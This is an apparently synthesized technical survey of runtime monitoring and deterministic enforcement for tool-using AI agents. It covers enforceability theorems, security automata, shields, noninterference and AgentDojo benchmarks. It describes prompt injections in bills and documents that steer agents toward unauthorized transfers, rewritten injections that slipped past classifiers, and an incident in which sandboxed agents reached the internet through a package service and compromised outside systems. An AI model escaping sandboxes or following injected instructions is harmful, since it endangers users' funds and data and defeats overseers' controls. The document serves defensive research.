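# Deterministic enforcement for AI agents: what the research establishes and how it relates to runtime monitoring

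## What it means to monitor an agent and to enforce a rule on it

Deterministic enforcement puts a fixed, rule-based check between an AI agent and its tools to block forbidden actions regardless of the language model's output. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as those for sending email, running commands or moving money. The idea comes from computer security. A US Air Force study described the basic component in 1972, and a proof published in 2000 established what kinds of rule such a component can enforce on an ordinary program. The idea became relevant to AI once developers connected language models to mailboxes, bank accounts and command lines, because no training method so far guarantees what a model will do with them.

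Many developers instead have a second language model review what the first one proposes, and some record the agent's behaviour and check it against a specification without interfering. People call all of these approaches monitoring, but evidence about one often does not apply to another.

### The agent loop and the place for a check

An agent works in a loop, roughly as *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The model receives a user's request and produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, does all the execution. It reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

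A gate is code that runs between the proposal of an action and its execution, and allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, uses the term "action boundary" for all the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources, including file access, command execution, network traffic and changes to stored data.

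An assistant might have three tools: read_file(path), send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount). If its user asks it to pay the bill in a file, the model proposes read_file, the runtime returns the text of the bill, the model proposes a transfer to the payee, and the runtime makes the payment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives three rules for a very similar assistant. It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, its transfers to any one recipient must stay under a daily cap, and it must send nothing more after the user revokes access.

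Now suppose the bill's author added a line telling the assistant to transfer money to a different account. This is a prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that steers an agent against its user's wishes. It can work because language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). Current models resist most injections, but none resists all of them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites results from the Gray Swan IPI Arena, where all 13 frontier models tested complied with some injections, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Even low rates matter, because an attacker who can plant text in many documents gets many tries.

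Deterministic enforcement does not change these percentages. Its designers assume that the model will sometimes propose the bad transfer, and they try to block it. The check does not depend on whether the proposal came from an injection, an ordinary mistake or a misaligned goal.

### Anderson's reference monitor

The Air Force had a comparable problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write and run arbitrary programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, therefore took as the threat a malicious user who already had legitimate access. The study's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

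- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Security researchers now call the second requirement complete mediation, which means that every route to a protected action passes through the check. If the assistant had a fourth tool that ran shell commands, and those commands could reach the bank's website, a check on transfer alone would protect very little.

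Anderson showed how a real system failed all three requirements. On the Honeywell HIS 635, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write files, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III is counted as part of the monitor, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into it, so it was not tamper-proof. Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and analysable.

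That apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, meaning the components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. The language model is outside it, and tools usually are too, unless the enforcement depends on them.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that work at a command line. The monitor's trusted base includes the operating-system kernel, the layer that traces system calls, the driver for a disposable copy of the file system, a network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, and the proof checker, compiler and runtime of the Lean 4 language. A modern kernel alone is many times the size of GCOS III, so Anderson's third requirement holds, at best, for the part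 of such a system that evaluates the policy. The rest must be assumed to work correctly, and the paper excludes kernel exploits and sandbox escapes from its scope.

### Reporting, intervening and estimating

Runtime verification is one of several activities called monitoring, and in its basic form it only reports. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define it as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. They describe a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. It typically does not change the program's execution when it finds a violation. It can work online, while the system runs, or offline, on a recording. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays the same recorded behaviour offline under several policies, so the randomness of a live model does not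 affect the comparison. A verdict on a recording comes too late to change what the agent did in that run.

A monitor can also output a number. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) logs the steps of an agent that repairs software bugs, fits a probabilistic model to them, and computes quantities such as the chance that the repair will succeed. It shows the results to a human on a dashboard and can also trigger alerts or automatic responses.

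Enforcement intervenes, and for that the software has to hold the action while it decides. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, separates observation events, which report activity, from decision events, which keep an operation waiting until the monitors have answered. A verdict that arrives after the email has left may trigger an apology or a clean-up, but it cannot prevent that email. Ferrando proves that a gate does prevent forbidden effects under four conditions:

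1. Every effect passes through a point where a gate can hold it.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so that the gate checks the true history.
3. A mandatory gate rejects every action that would break the policy, and does so before release.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really blocks the action.

The proof is a short induction. The empty history complies with the policy, a blocked request leaves the history unchanged, and a released request extends it to another compliant history. The second condition is easy to overlook. With a daily cap of 100, two simultaneous transfers of 60 to the same person can each pass a check that doesn't count the other, even though together they exceed the cap.

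In model-based monitoring, a second language model or a trained classifier reads the proposed action and estimates whether it is acceptable. Sistla and colleagues report that many production agents include such a monitor. It can assess intent and meaning, so it can judge questions that a lookup in a list cannot settle, such as whether an email contains personal data. But its verdict is an estimate, and the reviewing model is also open to prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such reviewers as "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors", because nobody can write down exactly which actions they will allow.

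These categories overlap, since a model-based monitor can block actions and a formal one may log them without blocking them. Where the verdict comes from and what happens after it are therefore separate questions.

A single email can involve all three activities. Suppose the assistant proposes a send_email call to an address the user has never written to. The gate holds the call and finds that the address is not on the approved list. A classifier then scores the body for personal data, and the gate blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A separate monitor records the attempt and reports at the end of the week that the assistant tried this four times. Ferrando tested a related combination on an agent that responds to computer incidents. One monitor required approval and a recent backup point before any repair, another inspected the destination and content of outgoing reports,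 and the chosen requirements needed both. In the email case, the approved list gives a firm guarantee, but the personal-data rule is only as good as the classifier because the gate enforces only the limit on the score.

Failed attempts also need to be handled differently for reporting than for blocking. If a monitor enters a permanent violation state when the assistant requests an unapproved transfer, a gate that relies on that monitor will reject every later request, including valid ones. Ferrando proposes that the gate check whether the current request is permissible given what has actually happened, while the audit record keeps the failed attempt.

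### What "deterministic" promises

Enforcement is deterministic if the same policy, history and proposed action always produce the same decision. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) defines the monitor as a function of the intercepted event and the trace so far, which returns "allow" if the contract permits the event and "deny" otherwise. The proof of correctness assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant event and reads it correctly, but it assumes nothing about the language model's behaviour. A prompt injection can therefore change what the model proposes, but not the monitor's decision on a given proposal.

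The monitor can still allow a command at one time and deny the same command at another, because the history is an input. Sistla and colleagues give an example with three shell commands. The first uploads a harmless report to an outside site, and the monitor allows it. The second overwrites the report with a confidential inventory. The third is identical to the first, but the monitor denies it because the file now carries a "sensitive" label. Tracking labels in this way is known as information-flow control.

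Repeatability alone offers limited protection. An operator can often configure a language model to give nearly identical output for identical input, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even deterministic inference can produce prohibited actions when an adversary alters the input. A reviewing model configured this way might always reject one phrasing of an attack but always accept a paraphrase. Rephrasing does not affect the daily cap, which depends only on recipient, amount and date.

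A deterministic check can also be consistently wrong, because it enforces the policy as written even if that isn't what people wanted. If the user meant a cap of 1,000 but someone typed 10,000, the gate will allow every transfer of 9,000. The check may also rely on coarse information about events. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if their contents are unrelated, so it may block a harmless upload.

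An action may also take a route that has no check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, could not open network connections directly. This restriction did not cover a shared service for downloading software packages, which the agents could reach and which could make outbound requests on their behalf. The agents reached the open internet through this service and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

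Engineers can reproduce and fix errors like these, but an attacker who finds one can also reproduce it.

### Terms for judging a gate

A trace is the sequence of actions a system performs in one run, and a policy is a precise rule for which traces are acceptable. If a policy caps daily transfers at 100, the trace "transfer 60 to Ann, transfer 50 to Ann" on one day breaks it at the second step. This policy is a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone later. A liveness property instead requires that something eventually happen, such as a receipt following each payment.

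Soundness means no violating trace gets past the enforcer, whatever the model proposes. Transparency means the enforcer leaves compliant traces unchanged. Either is easy to achieve without the other, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and a gate that allows everything is transparent. Definitions of transparency differ slightly. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) accepts a modified run if it is in some sense equivalent to the original, whereas Ray requires that the gate never block or alter any step of a compliant trace.

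A gate that depends on a fallible judgement has error rates instead of these absolutes. It can miss a violation or block a compliant action, which is a false alarm. Ray defines the miss rate as a share of violating actions and the false-alarm rate as a share of compliant ones, so the denominators differ. If the assistant makes 1,000 calls a week and two of them break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 1% stops about ten compliant calls in order to catch at most two violations.

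### AgentDojo and its two measures

Many experiments on agent defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and a stored state that the tools change. A user task is something a legitimate user might want, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attack text where the agent will come across it, for example in a file or an email. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases, and the first version of the benchmark has 629 cases across the four environments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)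 reports over 900 cases in the current version.

Attack success is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Task success, or utility, is the share in which it completes the user's task. Researchers measure utility both with and without attacks, and under attack a case counts only if the agent also causes no adversarial side effects. Ordinary program code computes both measures, mainly from the state of the environment after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

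The two figures should be reported together, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) prefer to combine them into a single figure, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule.

Attack success and a gate's miss rate are different measures. *Bounded Agents* describes cases in which the attacker's tool call ran but AgentDojo did not score a success, because the data the attacker wanted was not yet in the agent's context. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a relaxed count that includes attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments. Attack success may also be low because the model ignored the injection, leaving the gate nothing to stop. *Bounded Agents* avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the model were fully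 compromised.

Another weakness of AgentDojo is that its standard attacks are fixed texts. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the injections repeatedly, telling it only whether each one succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text, had stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that model, and only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did no worse against the rewritten ones. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the percentages may not transfer to current agents. The pattern is still what one would expect, because rewording an injection does not change the recipient or the amount of the transfer it asks for.

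## Theorems on which policies a program monitor can enforce

No gate can enforce every rule, because some rules depend on what a program will do later, some on what it would have done with different inputs, and some on events that software cannot block. Security researchers proved these limits in a series of papers beginning in 2000. They were studying ordinary programs, but their main results allow the program to attempt any sequence of actions, so the limits also apply when a language model chooses the actions.

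### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies execution monitoring, his term for mechanisms that watch the steps of a running program and terminate it when the next step would break the policy. These mechanisms include reference monitors and firewalls but not compilers and theorem provers, because those analyse the program's text and can learn about runs that have not happened.

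A policy, in his definition, is any yes-or-no condition on the set of all traces a program can produce. He kept the definition broad so that it would not settle the answer in advance, and then derived three restrictions from the monitor's situation:

1. A monitor observes only the current run. The policy must therefore come down to a test that each trace passes or fails by itself, and a program complies if all its traces pass. A policy of this form is called a property.
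2. A monitor has no information about the future. If a finite trace fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too, because the program might stop before it reaches a continuation that would have put things right.
3. A monitor has to act after finitely many steps. If an infinite trace fails the test, some finite prefix of it must already fail.

If a rule requires a receipt after every payment, the trace "pay" breaks the rule and the trace "pay, send receipt" complies with it. If the monitor allows the payment, the program may stop before sending the receipt. If the monitor blocks the payment, it also blocks the compliant trace.

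Policies that meet all three restrictions are safety properties, so no execution monitor exists for a policy that is not one. Writing σ ≼ τ for "σ is a prefix of τ", the standard definitions are:

- P is a safety property if every trace σ that violates P has a finite prefix σ′ such that every τ with σ′ ≼ τ also violates P.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite trace σ there is some τ with σ ≼ τ that satisfies P.

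For the daily cap on transfers, σ′ ends at the transfer that exceeds the cap. The receipt rule is a liveness property, since a program can always send the missing receipts later. Many rules combine safety and liveness requirements, and Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A developer can therefore split "pay only approved invoices, and send a receipt for each" and have a gate enforce the approval part.

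In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, the monitor blocks every action by the seller except delivering the service. The seller can still stop without delivering, and no execution monitor can prevent that.

The theorem implies that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces a weaker one, although it blocks some runs that the weaker policy allows. It also implies that monitors running together enforce all their policies, so developers can write and check each rule separately.

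A gate in front of an agent usually refuses a call and lets the agent continue, whereas these monitors terminate the program. Schneider considered monitors that may do either, and found that adding the option to refuse does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

### A security automaton for confidential files

The same paper gives a notation for safety policies, the security automaton, which a computer can execute directly. A security automaton has a set of states, at least one of them initial, and a transition function that maps a state and an action to the next state, or to several possible next states in the general definition. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. If the automaton has a transition from its current state for the action that the program is about to take, the monitor allows the action and the automaton takes the transition. Otherwise, the monitor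 stops the program.

Schneider's first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. For an email assistant, the rule "no external email after reading a confidential file" also needs only two states:

| Current state | Assistant reads a confidential file | Assistant sends an external email | Assistant does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (initial) | go to Exposed | stay in Clean | stay in Clean |
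| Exposed | stay in Exposed | no transition, so block | stay in Exposed |

Suppose the assistant emails a price quote to a customer, reads the salary file and then emails a summary to a colleague. The automaton stays in Clean after the first email, moves to Exposed after the file is read, and stays there after the second email because the colleague's address is internal. The gate allows all three actions.

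On another day the assistant reads the salary file, reads the public price list and then tries to email the quote to the customer. The automaton moves to Exposed and stays there. Exposed has no transition for the email, so the gate blocks it. The email is the same in both traces. The rule depends on the order of the actions, not on what the email says.

This automaton stores a single bit. A daily cap needs a running total for each recipient. Some safety properties, such as a requirement that a variable always equal the sum of all its earlier values, need memory that grows without limit. Schneider saw no sign that real security policies need unlimited memory.

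He was more concerned about the labels on the transitions. Complete mediation also depends on these labels, because "sends an external email" has to cover every way of sending a message to someone outside, including a calendar invitation to an outside guest.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares two kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only accept the next action or halt the program. If enforcement must be both sound and transparent, it can enforce exactly those safety properties that a computer can check and that the empty trace satisfies. An edit automaton can also suppress an action or insert one of its own.

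An edit automaton gets its extra power from delaying actions. It can withhold a series of actions while the program runs as if they had succeeded, and carry them out only once the series as a whole complies with the policy. Database transactions are similar in that a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

Consider a program that takes a lock on a shared file, writes to the file and must later release the lock. The policy is that a release follows every acquisition. This is not a safety property, because "acquire" by itself breaks the policy while "acquire, write, release" complies. Halting can even make matters worse, since a program that the monitor halts after "acquire" never releases the lock. An edit automaton handles the case as follows:

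| Program attempts | Edit automaton's response | Actions that have really happened |
|---|---|---|
| acquire | suppress and store it | none |
| write | suppress and store it | none |
| release | carry out all three in order | acquire, write, release |

If the program never attempts the release, nothing happens to the file, and an empty trace complies. If the program attempts the release, all three actions take place in their original order, so the monitor leaves the compliant trace unchanged.

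Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for infinite renewal properties, provided the empty trace complies and a computer can check whether any finite trace does. An infinite trace complies with an infinite renewal property if and only if infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. Whenever the trace so far complies, the automaton can carry out everything it has stored. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

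With a second lock, the policy falls outside the class. Suppose a program acquires locks 1 and 2, then releases and reacquires lock 1, does the same with lock 2, and keeps alternating between them forever. The run complies because the program releases each lock after every acquisition. But after its first action the program always holds at least one lock, so no prefix complies except the empty one. The edit automaton would therefore store actions forever and never carry any out.

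Delay also fails when the program needs a real response before it can continue. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then suppress the email. Irreversible tool calls raise the same difficulty for AI agents. A monitor also cannot delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, or insert one that requires a secret key it lacks.

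Khoury and Hallé (2018) state in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* that the lock policy is enforceable only if the monitor can both suppress and insert every action between acquiring the lock and releasing it.

Edit automata also require the policy's author to specify where to suppress or insert actions, as well as which traces are acceptable. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* presents a way to generate the enforcer automatically from a logical formula, which avoids this extra work for a class of safety properties that suppression alone can enforce.

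### What a monitor can compute

The three restrictions on execution monitors don't require that a computer be able to carry out the test. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses the theory of computation to compare monitoring with two other ways of enforcing a policy. It models a program as a Turing machine that records its security-relevant events on a separate tape. The first event on this tape encodes the program, so the monitor can inspect the program's text too.

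In this model, even the policy "the program must eventually halt" would meet all three restrictions. The first event contains the program's text, so a test that didn't have to be computable could immediately reject any program that will run forever. No computer can perform that test, because doing so would solve the halting problem. The paper therefore follows earlier work by Viswanathan and adds a fourth restriction, that a computer must be able to decide the test for every finite trace.

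Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs. It enforces exactly the decidable policies, those for which some procedure always gives the right answer in finite time. "The program halts within 100 steps" is decidable, because the analysis can simulate 100 steps on every input the program could read in that time. "The program never writes to the boot sector of the disk" is undecidable, but a monitor can enforce it by intervening when the program is about to write there.

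Every policy that a monitor can enforce is co-recursively enumerable, meaning that some procedure rejects every violating program in finite time but may run forever on a compliant one. Hamlen and colleagues showed that this class also contains policies that no monitor can enforce, whereas earlier work had taken it to contain only enforceable ones.

Program rewriting changes the program before it runs. A rewriter is a computable function R that turns every program M into a program R(M) that satisfies the policy. If M already satisfied the policy, R(M) must behave equivalently to M. The rewriter does not have to determine whether M satisfied the policy, so it can enforce some policies that monitors cannot.

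The paper's example is a directory containing a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. Deciding whether an arbitrary program complies is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, which no monitor can do. A rewriter instead changes the operation that lists the directory so that it omits the file. This change doesn't affect programs that would have ignored the file, and it prevents the others from reacting to it. The software around an AI agent could apply the same idea by deleting the file's name from a tool result before the model reads it.

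Rewriting cannot enforce every policy either. If two programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program must halt on at least one input.

### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Some safety properties are unenforceable for the more practical reason that halting the program does not prevent a violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program halts, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

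Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory in 2012. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and others that it can only observe. They represent the passage of time by an observable action called "tick", and compare two policies:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. The policy is enforceable.
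- A delivery must follow every request within three time units, unless the system stops first. The trace "request, tick, tick, tick" complies. If another tick comes before the delivery, the trace breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. The policy is unenforceable.

Their theorem gives three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a policy to be enforceable. The empty trace must comply, a computer must be able to decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one, and every violation must occur at a controllable action. This last condition means that each violating trace has a finite prefix that ends in a controllable action and that no continuation can make compliant.

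For policies written as finite-state automata, software can check these conditions and then generate the monitor, although the check can require a lot of computation in the worst case (it is PSPACE-complete). No algorithm can do this for all policies written as pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack for tasks such as undoing steps in reverse order.

When a monitor cannot control the harmful event, it has to block something earlier. Suppose the assistant can schedule a payment that the bank makes at midnight, and the user may withdraw approval at any time before then. The rule forbids any payment after the user withdraws approval. In the trace "schedule, withdraw approval, pay", the user performs the second action and the bank the third. The monitor controls only the scheduling, and at that point the rule has not yet been broken.

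If nobody can cancel a scheduled payment, the gate can guarantee the rule only by refusing to schedule any payments. This stricter policy also blocks payments that the user would have continued to approve. Khoury and Hallé prove a general result of this kind for monitors that can suppress some actions and only observe the rest. If such a monitor may also drop actions from compliant runs, it can enforce a policy exactly when it can enforce some stricter safety policy by halting the program in time.

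The other solution is to give the gate more control. If the bank accepts cancellations, the gate can allow the payment and insert a cancellation when the user withdraws approval. Khoury and Hallé distinguish four kinds of action, depending on whether the monitor can suppress them, insert them, do both or do neither. They class sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not insert. They also prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the number of policies it can enforce.

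Which policies count as enforceable depends heavily on how strictly the transparency requirement limits a monitor's changes to a run. Khoury and Hallé show that if a monitor may delete anything from any run, it can "enforce" every policy that the empty trace satisfies by deleting everything. They conclude that practical monitors need a tighter definition that lets a monitor remove only the actions that break the policy.

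### Shields for agents that learn

Working out how early to block is easy for a single scheduled payment but difficult when many actions interact. Shields automate the calculation. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem et al., 2015) introduced them for systems that must produce an output at every step and so cannot halt. A shield checks each output and replaces it if it would lead to a violation of a safety property. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error, an early application of runtime enforcement to learned behaviour.

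An algorithm builds such a shield by solving a safety game between the agent, which chooses actions, and its environment, which responds to them. The agent wins if no forbidden state ever occurs. The algorithm starts with the set of forbidden states. It then adds every state where, whatever action the agent takes, some response leads into the set, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. During operation, the shield permits an action only if no response to it leads into the set.

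Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank as an example. In a simplified version, the tank holds 10 litres and must not overflow. Once the agent opens the valve, it stays open for three steps, and each step adds either one or two litres, an amount the agent does not control.

The algorithm works backwards from an overflow. With one step to go, 9 litres is too much, because two more would make 11. With two steps to go, 7 litres is too much, and with three steps to go, 5 litres is. The shield therefore lets the agent open the valve at 4 litres but not at 5. A check covering only one step would let the agent open the valve at 8 litres, and the tank could then overflow on the next step with nothing to prevent it.

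The shield can observe the inflow but not prevent it, as with the clock ticks in the theory of Basin and colleagues, so it has to act at the valve. It also blocks some openings that would have been safe, since 5 litres plus three small inflows makes only 8 litres.

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Both methods work during and after training. However, the guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is correct, and it fails if, for example, a step can add three litres when the model rules that out. Shields are hard to transfer to language-model agents because nobody has a small and accurate model of how the web or a user's correspondents will respond.

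### Secrecy as a property of many runs

The automaton for confidential files blocks a price quote that has nothing to do with salaries. A more precise rule would allow any external email that reveals nothing about the confidential file. Computer scientists call the strict form of this requirement noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982 to mean that high-clearance users' commands do not affect what low-clearance users observe.

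*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) expresses noninterference as a condition on T, the set of all traces a deterministic system can produce. For every trace t in T, there must be a trace t′ in T that has the same public events as t but no secret inputs. Whether t is acceptable therefore depends on which other traces the system can produce. The paper introduces the term "hyperproperty" for conditions on sets of traces.

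Suppose the assistant reads the salary file and then emails a supplier to propose a meeting at three o'clock. If it would have proposed three whatever the file contained, the email reveals nothing about the file. But if it proposes three when the director earns more than a million and four otherwise, the email reveals to anyone who knows this rule that the director earns more than a million. The trace is the same in both cases, so no test of that trace can distinguish them.

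A monitor that observes only one run can therefore enforce only a stricter rule. Schneider had already noted that execution monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a policy that implies its absence but is not equivalent to it. The two-state automaton is an example if email is the only way for data to leave, because nothing leaves after the assistant reads the file, whatever the file contains. Systems that attach labels to data, such as Tether, block fewer harmless actions than the automaton does, but they still block some.

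Blocking can also cause a leak. Removing traces from a system never makes it violate a safety property, but it can make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies a policy that requires the set of possible outputs to be the same whatever the secret is. If every trace is removed except those that output the secret bit's value, the system reveals the secret every time. Similarly, if a gate blocks a routine email only when the salary file contains a certain name, a recipient who notices the missing email may learn that the name is there.

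Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation can be demonstrated with a set of at most k finite traces. Observational determinism, for example, is a 2-safety hyperproperty, which requires any two runs that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same. They prove that checking a k-safety hyperproperty of one system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side.

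For an AI agent, this would mean running the same task twice with different confidential files and comparing the outgoing emails. A language model that samples its output at random may write different emails even when nothing leaks, so the comparison would need to control for that randomness.

Policy languages must also support such comparisons. Standard temporal logics, used to write rules about the order of events, can refer to only one trace at a time. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore propose two logics whose formulas can refer to several at once.

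### Enforceable and monitorable policies

A monitor that only reports does not need to prevent anything, so one might expect it to handle every policy that a gate can enforce and more besides. The actual relationship is less simple. After each step, such a monitor gives one of three verdicts on the run so far:

- True, if every possible continuation satisfies the policy.
- False, if no possible continuation satisfies it.
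- Undecided, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

A policy is monitorable if, after any finite trace, some continuation would still produce a verdict of true or false. Usage varies, and Khoury and Hallé use "monitorable" to mean enforceable. With the definition given here, the two ideas come apart:

| Policy | Definite verdict the monitor can reach | Enforceable by halting? | Enforceable by an edit automaton? |
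|---|---|---|---|
| No external email after a confidential read | False, at the email | Yes | Yes |
| A delivery within three time units of every request | False, at a clock tick | No | Only if it can make the delivery itself |
| Any run that does something must include an audit | True, at the audit | No | Yes, if all earlier actions can wait |
| A release after every acquisition of a single lock | None | No | Yes, if the actions in between can wait |

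The delivery deadline is monitorable because a monitor can report a miss as soon as the deadline passes, although it could not have prevented the miss. The lock rule is not monitorable. Whatever has happened so far, the program may still release the lock every time it acquires it, or it may acquire the lock once more and keep it forever, so a monitor cannot reach a verdict while the program runs. An edit automaton can still enforce the rule, because it only has to make sure that the actions it carries out comply, without determining whether the program's original sequence of actions would have complied.

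Some of these questions can be answered once a run ends. If the complete log ends with the lock still held, the run broke the rule. Comparing several logs can expose violations that can't be detected from any one of them. If two deterministic runs received the same public inputs but different confidential files, and sent different emails to the same outsider, the difference between the emails proves a leak.

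## Theorems on which policies a gate on tool calls can enforce

The theorems about program monitors carry over only partly to tool calls, because an agent differs from an ordinary program in three ways. First, its effects are often irreversible. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for grouping tool calls into transactions, gives the example of a travel booking. The agent can get a refund on the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot take back the confirmation email. Second, tool calls carry data such as names and amounts, which can take an unlimited number of values, so no table can list every possible call. Third, some rules depend on meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data.

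Ray adds that text from outsiders can steer what the agent proposes. No single theorem in that paper covers all of these differences, and Ray states which ones each result handles.

### What a gate can enforce when its facts are right

Ray's gate takes three inputs: the history of past effects, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions called predicates, such as "is this recipient on the approved list?". A blocked action adds nothing to the history. Theorem 1 assumes the answers are correct, and a separate statistical theory covers predicates whose answers can be wrong.

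The policy takes the form of an automaton with more memory than Schneider's. Besides a finite set of states, it has registers that can each hold a data value, such as the name of the logged-in user, and a counter for each key, such as a recipient. A finite trace is a good prefix if at least one continuation of it complies with the policy. Theorem 1 says that a deterministic gate of this kind can enforce a policy, soundly and transparently, if and only if:

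- at least one trace complies with the policy,
- the policy is a safety property, and
- an automaton of this kind recognises exactly its good prefixes.

One direction of the proof builds a gate from the automaton. The gate runs the automaton on the effects so far. When the agent proposes an action, the gate computes the state that would come next. If that state is forbidden, the gate blocks the action and the automaton stays in its current state. A bad prefix therefore never occurs, which makes the gate sound. Every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate never interferes with one.

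Conversely, any policy that a gate enforces must be a safety property. Suppose the policy is not one. Then some infinite trace x violates it even though every finite prefix of x has a compliant continuation. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time. At step t, the gate has the same inputs as it would on some compliant trace that begins with the same t actions. Transparency requires the gate to allow action t on that trace, and because the gate is deterministic, it also allows action t on x. By induction, the gate allows all of x, so it is not sound.

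This last step depends on the definition of soundness. Ray's formal definition excludes only traces with bad finite prefixes, and x has none. The argument works if soundness requires the complete infinite trace to comply.

A developer can build the automaton from the gate's own state machine by running it on a finite trace and rejecting the trace as soon as the gate does anything other than allow. The automaton then accepts exactly the good prefixes.

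Ray also shows that neither random choices nor substitution enlarges the class of policies a gate can enforce. The same argument applies to a gate that makes random choices, since it must allow each step of x with probability one. Replacing one call with another can still make a gate less disruptive. If 40 remains under a cap, for example, the gate could replace a transfer of 50 with one of 40.

### A payment that nobody can hold back

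An edit automaton can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, even though this rule, like the receipt rule, is not a safety property. It holds each payment until the program attempts the confirmation.

Ray's gate must allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it. If the gate allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the run violates the rule and nothing can retract the payment. If the gate blocks a payment that the agent would have confirmed, it alters the compliant trace "pay, confirm". Substituting a different action also alters that trace, and substituting an equivalent payment is no better than allowing the original. Gates of this kind therefore enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata.

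Software that can delay an effect recovers some of the lost enforcement power. *Cordon* (2026) describes a runtime that holds external effects until the whole transaction has passed validation, then releases them. This works when the agent can finish the transaction without the result of the payment. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's receipt number, the payment must happen before the confirmation is written, and Cordon can then only record the payment or try to compensate for it.

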